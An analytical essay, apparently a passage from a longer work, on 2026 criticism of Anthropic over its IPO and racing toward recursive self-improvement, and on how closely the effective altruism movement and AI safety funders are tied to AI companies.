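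The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives the charges in more detail. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped promises to pause unsafe development. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all", but in October the company told investors that its model Claude was writing more than 90% of its own code. The institute also complained that a draft Anthropic bill, leaked in October, would weaken state laws.

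The Future of Life Institute campaigns against this kind of AI development, so it is not neutral. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has a more mixed opinion of the company, also lends support to the complaint about the bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

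More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the company had counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies for most of its history. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. That is partly a judgement about who is ahead, because anyone who thinks superintelligence will probably be fatal will most fear the company that seems closest to building it, however careful that company is.

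### From one company to the movement

All of this is criticism of Anthropic. Connor Williams (2026) extends it to the movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that the movement is now too close to the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future from people, and he wants humanists to lead instead. AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety launched in 2025, published his essay on the day of the share sale. Williams and the organiser of the statement are therefore not independent critics, although a shared publisher doesn't make either of them wrong.

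Williams makes two separate charges, one about effective altruists' ties to AI companies and the other about their views on machines replacing people. An effective altruist could own Anthropic shares, have a dozen friends there and still be horrified by the idea of machines replacing people. Another could think a universe full of happy AIs would be a fine outcome without having ties to any company. Rules about conflicts of interest might therefore help with the first charge but not the second.

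Torres (2026), who publishes a newsletter, goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that its share sale will bring the movement many billions of dollars. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

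The amounts are large. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. By late November the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to closer to $1 trillion, which would reduce the pledge to about $75 billion. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be almost $4 billion a year. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, an opinion piece hostile to the movement, puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion.

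The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, some of them got rich at AI companies, and their donations could now support the groups that are supposed to check those companies. A group that tests Anthropic's models might hesitate to publish a damaging result if its donors' wealth depended on Anthropic's share price, even if no donor ever raised the issue.

But this is mostly a prediction. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard reported that their charitable priorities were still uncertain. Some of the money may go to global health or animal welfare, and nonprofits in both fields are hoping for it. Peter Singer called it a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

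### The case for working inside AI companies

Anthropic answers its critics by saying it wants a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to this vision.

A second argument, which Anthropic's staff seem to find persuasive, is that if somebody is going to build superintelligent AI anyway, it should be the people who take the danger most seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this reasoning in order to reject it. Fortune (2026) reported his view that people at Anthropic know how dangerous the technology is but are "locked in a race" to build it before anyone else. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake.

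Joe Carlsmith made the opposite move, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and came to lead the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. The team summed up the hypotheses it was testing as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and write the document that sets out how it should behave. He had spent years studying how an AI might come to pursue bad aims, and few jobs offer a more direct way to act on that concern, since outside researchers can't write those instructions.

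People inside a company can also study its most capable models before anyone else, and can argue against a dangerous plan while it can still be changed. If they fail, they can resign and speak publicly with credibility. Coxon's post about his resignation reached a very large audience, largely because he had just left a job building these systems.

The drawbacks are harder for outsiders to see. Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy wanted to explain its reasoning so fully that a reader who didn't trust the staff could still check it. Employees of an AI company have less freedom to do this. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Carlsmith showed his own post to the communications staff at both organisations before publishing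 it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

Safety-minded employees also help their company compete. Daniel Filan of METR, a group that tests AI models, made this point by saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

Mowshowitz says the disagreement depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it mainly takes good management and people who care, Anthropic has a reasonable chance of succeeding. If it is much harder, being the best of the available companies isn't enough, and employing careful people may only make a dangerous project look respectable.

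### Which ties date from 2015 to 2018

Both accusations treat the movement's network as one continuous thing. In fact its parts have very different ages:

| Tie | When it began |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, later co-founders of Anthropic, discuss which charities do the most good | Before 2015, as doctoral students |
| Amodei, Olah and Christiano advise Open Philanthropy | By 2016 |
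| Karnofsky shares a house with Amodei and Christiano | By March 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI and Karnofsky joins its board | 2017 |
| Anthropic hires early staff from AI safety and effective altruism | From 2021 |
| Horizon places fellows in Washington | About 2022 |
| Karnofsky and Carlsmith join Anthropic | 2025 |
| Anthropic's founders and staff hold publicly traded shares | November 2026 |

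The friendships and advisory relationships began before the developments that now make them politically important. When Karnofsky and Amodei were housemates, there was no Anthropic to invest in and hardly any AI regulation to lobby over. The period therefore helps to explain why many of the same people were involved later, but not what they did once they had power.

The personal ties are also easier to trace for early 2017 than for later years, because Open Philanthropy stopped disclosing them in August 2017. Outsiders have to rely on journalists and on what people choose to reveal about newer ties.

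### Telling influence from acquaintance

To show that one group steers another, a critic has to identify something the first group did and a decision the second group made, and give a reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. Most of the accusations include no such reason, and some include no action by the first group.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that a network of effective altruists helped him stage his resignation for the press. Coxon's earlier fears make him a less surprising convert than some reports suggested, but they also make it more likely that he would have quit without anyone's help. He left two months before his shares vested, which is an expensive way to get publicity, and Goertzel accepts that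 his fears seem sincere. Messages in which other people planned the timing would be much better evidence of staging than shared friends.

The best case for political influence is probably SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. According to *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an article in From the New World by an opponent of the bill, the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it and "drafted the bill in all but name". This case involves a named organisation, a specific act and a text that legislators voted on. But sponsoring a bill is an open and ordinary way to influence policy. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, and the state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

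The dispute over SB 1047 suggests that AI safety groups and AI companies don't act as a single network. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic refused to support the bill until legislators had removed important provisions. So a safety nonprofit and the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism wanted different laws two years before their public break.

Someone could test the effect of the Horizon fellowships by comparing congressional offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one. If the fellows had an influence, the offices that received them should later sponsor different bills or ask different questions at hearings than the other offices do. Without the comparison, an office that was already interested in AI risk will look as though its fellow persuaded it.

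The former OpenAI employee's account is fairly direct evidence of influence in the other direction, since he describes how company review discouraged research. But it is one anonymous person's experience, and it concerns OpenAI's own staff, not the movement's charities. A commenter on the 2023 forum post raised a point closer to Williams's charge. He cited Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, who had written that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so might reduce their influence. Funders could also refuse because they expect such campaigns to fail, so records of their reasons would be more useful than the refusals themselves.

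People at MIRI and Russell's centre signed the statement against Anthropic, even though the company's founders included former advisers to the signers' own funder. This is some evidence that early grants did not secure lasting loyalty. But a list of signers can't show who stayed silent, and the people with the most to lose are those who hope for money from Anthropic's shareholders in the next few years. Researchers could check whether groups with such donors rate Anthropic's safety more generously than groups without them.

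### Fewer people use the name

Many people who work on AI safety no longer call themselves effective altruists. Some dropped the name because of Bankman-Fried's fraud. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 post on the movement's forum, describes watching a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists start to identify only as people working on AI safety. According to the post, they felt that the movement had pointed them to the right problem and had nothing more to teach them. They also wanted to build political alliances, and the moral language of a small movement made that harder.

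*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, from October 2025, reports a similar mood at Constellation, an office in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. Some people there saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade, and didn't mind. People elsewhere wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. The author rejected both ideas and thought the movement should make the transition to advanced AI part of its identity.

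A researcher can stop identifying with the movement and keep the same funder, friends and opinions, so denying membership isn't always proof of independence. But critics who ignore denials can end up counting anyone who once attended a conference as a member. The Amodeis are hard to classify because they have never claimed the label, yet their company hired many people who did.

Transformer describes AI safety and effective altruism as distinct but "deeply entangled". Many of the field's best-known people still speak at the movement's conferences and share its donors. In Transformer's view, the public can now hardly tell the two apart, so researchers who have stopped calling themselves effective altruists may still be called that by others.
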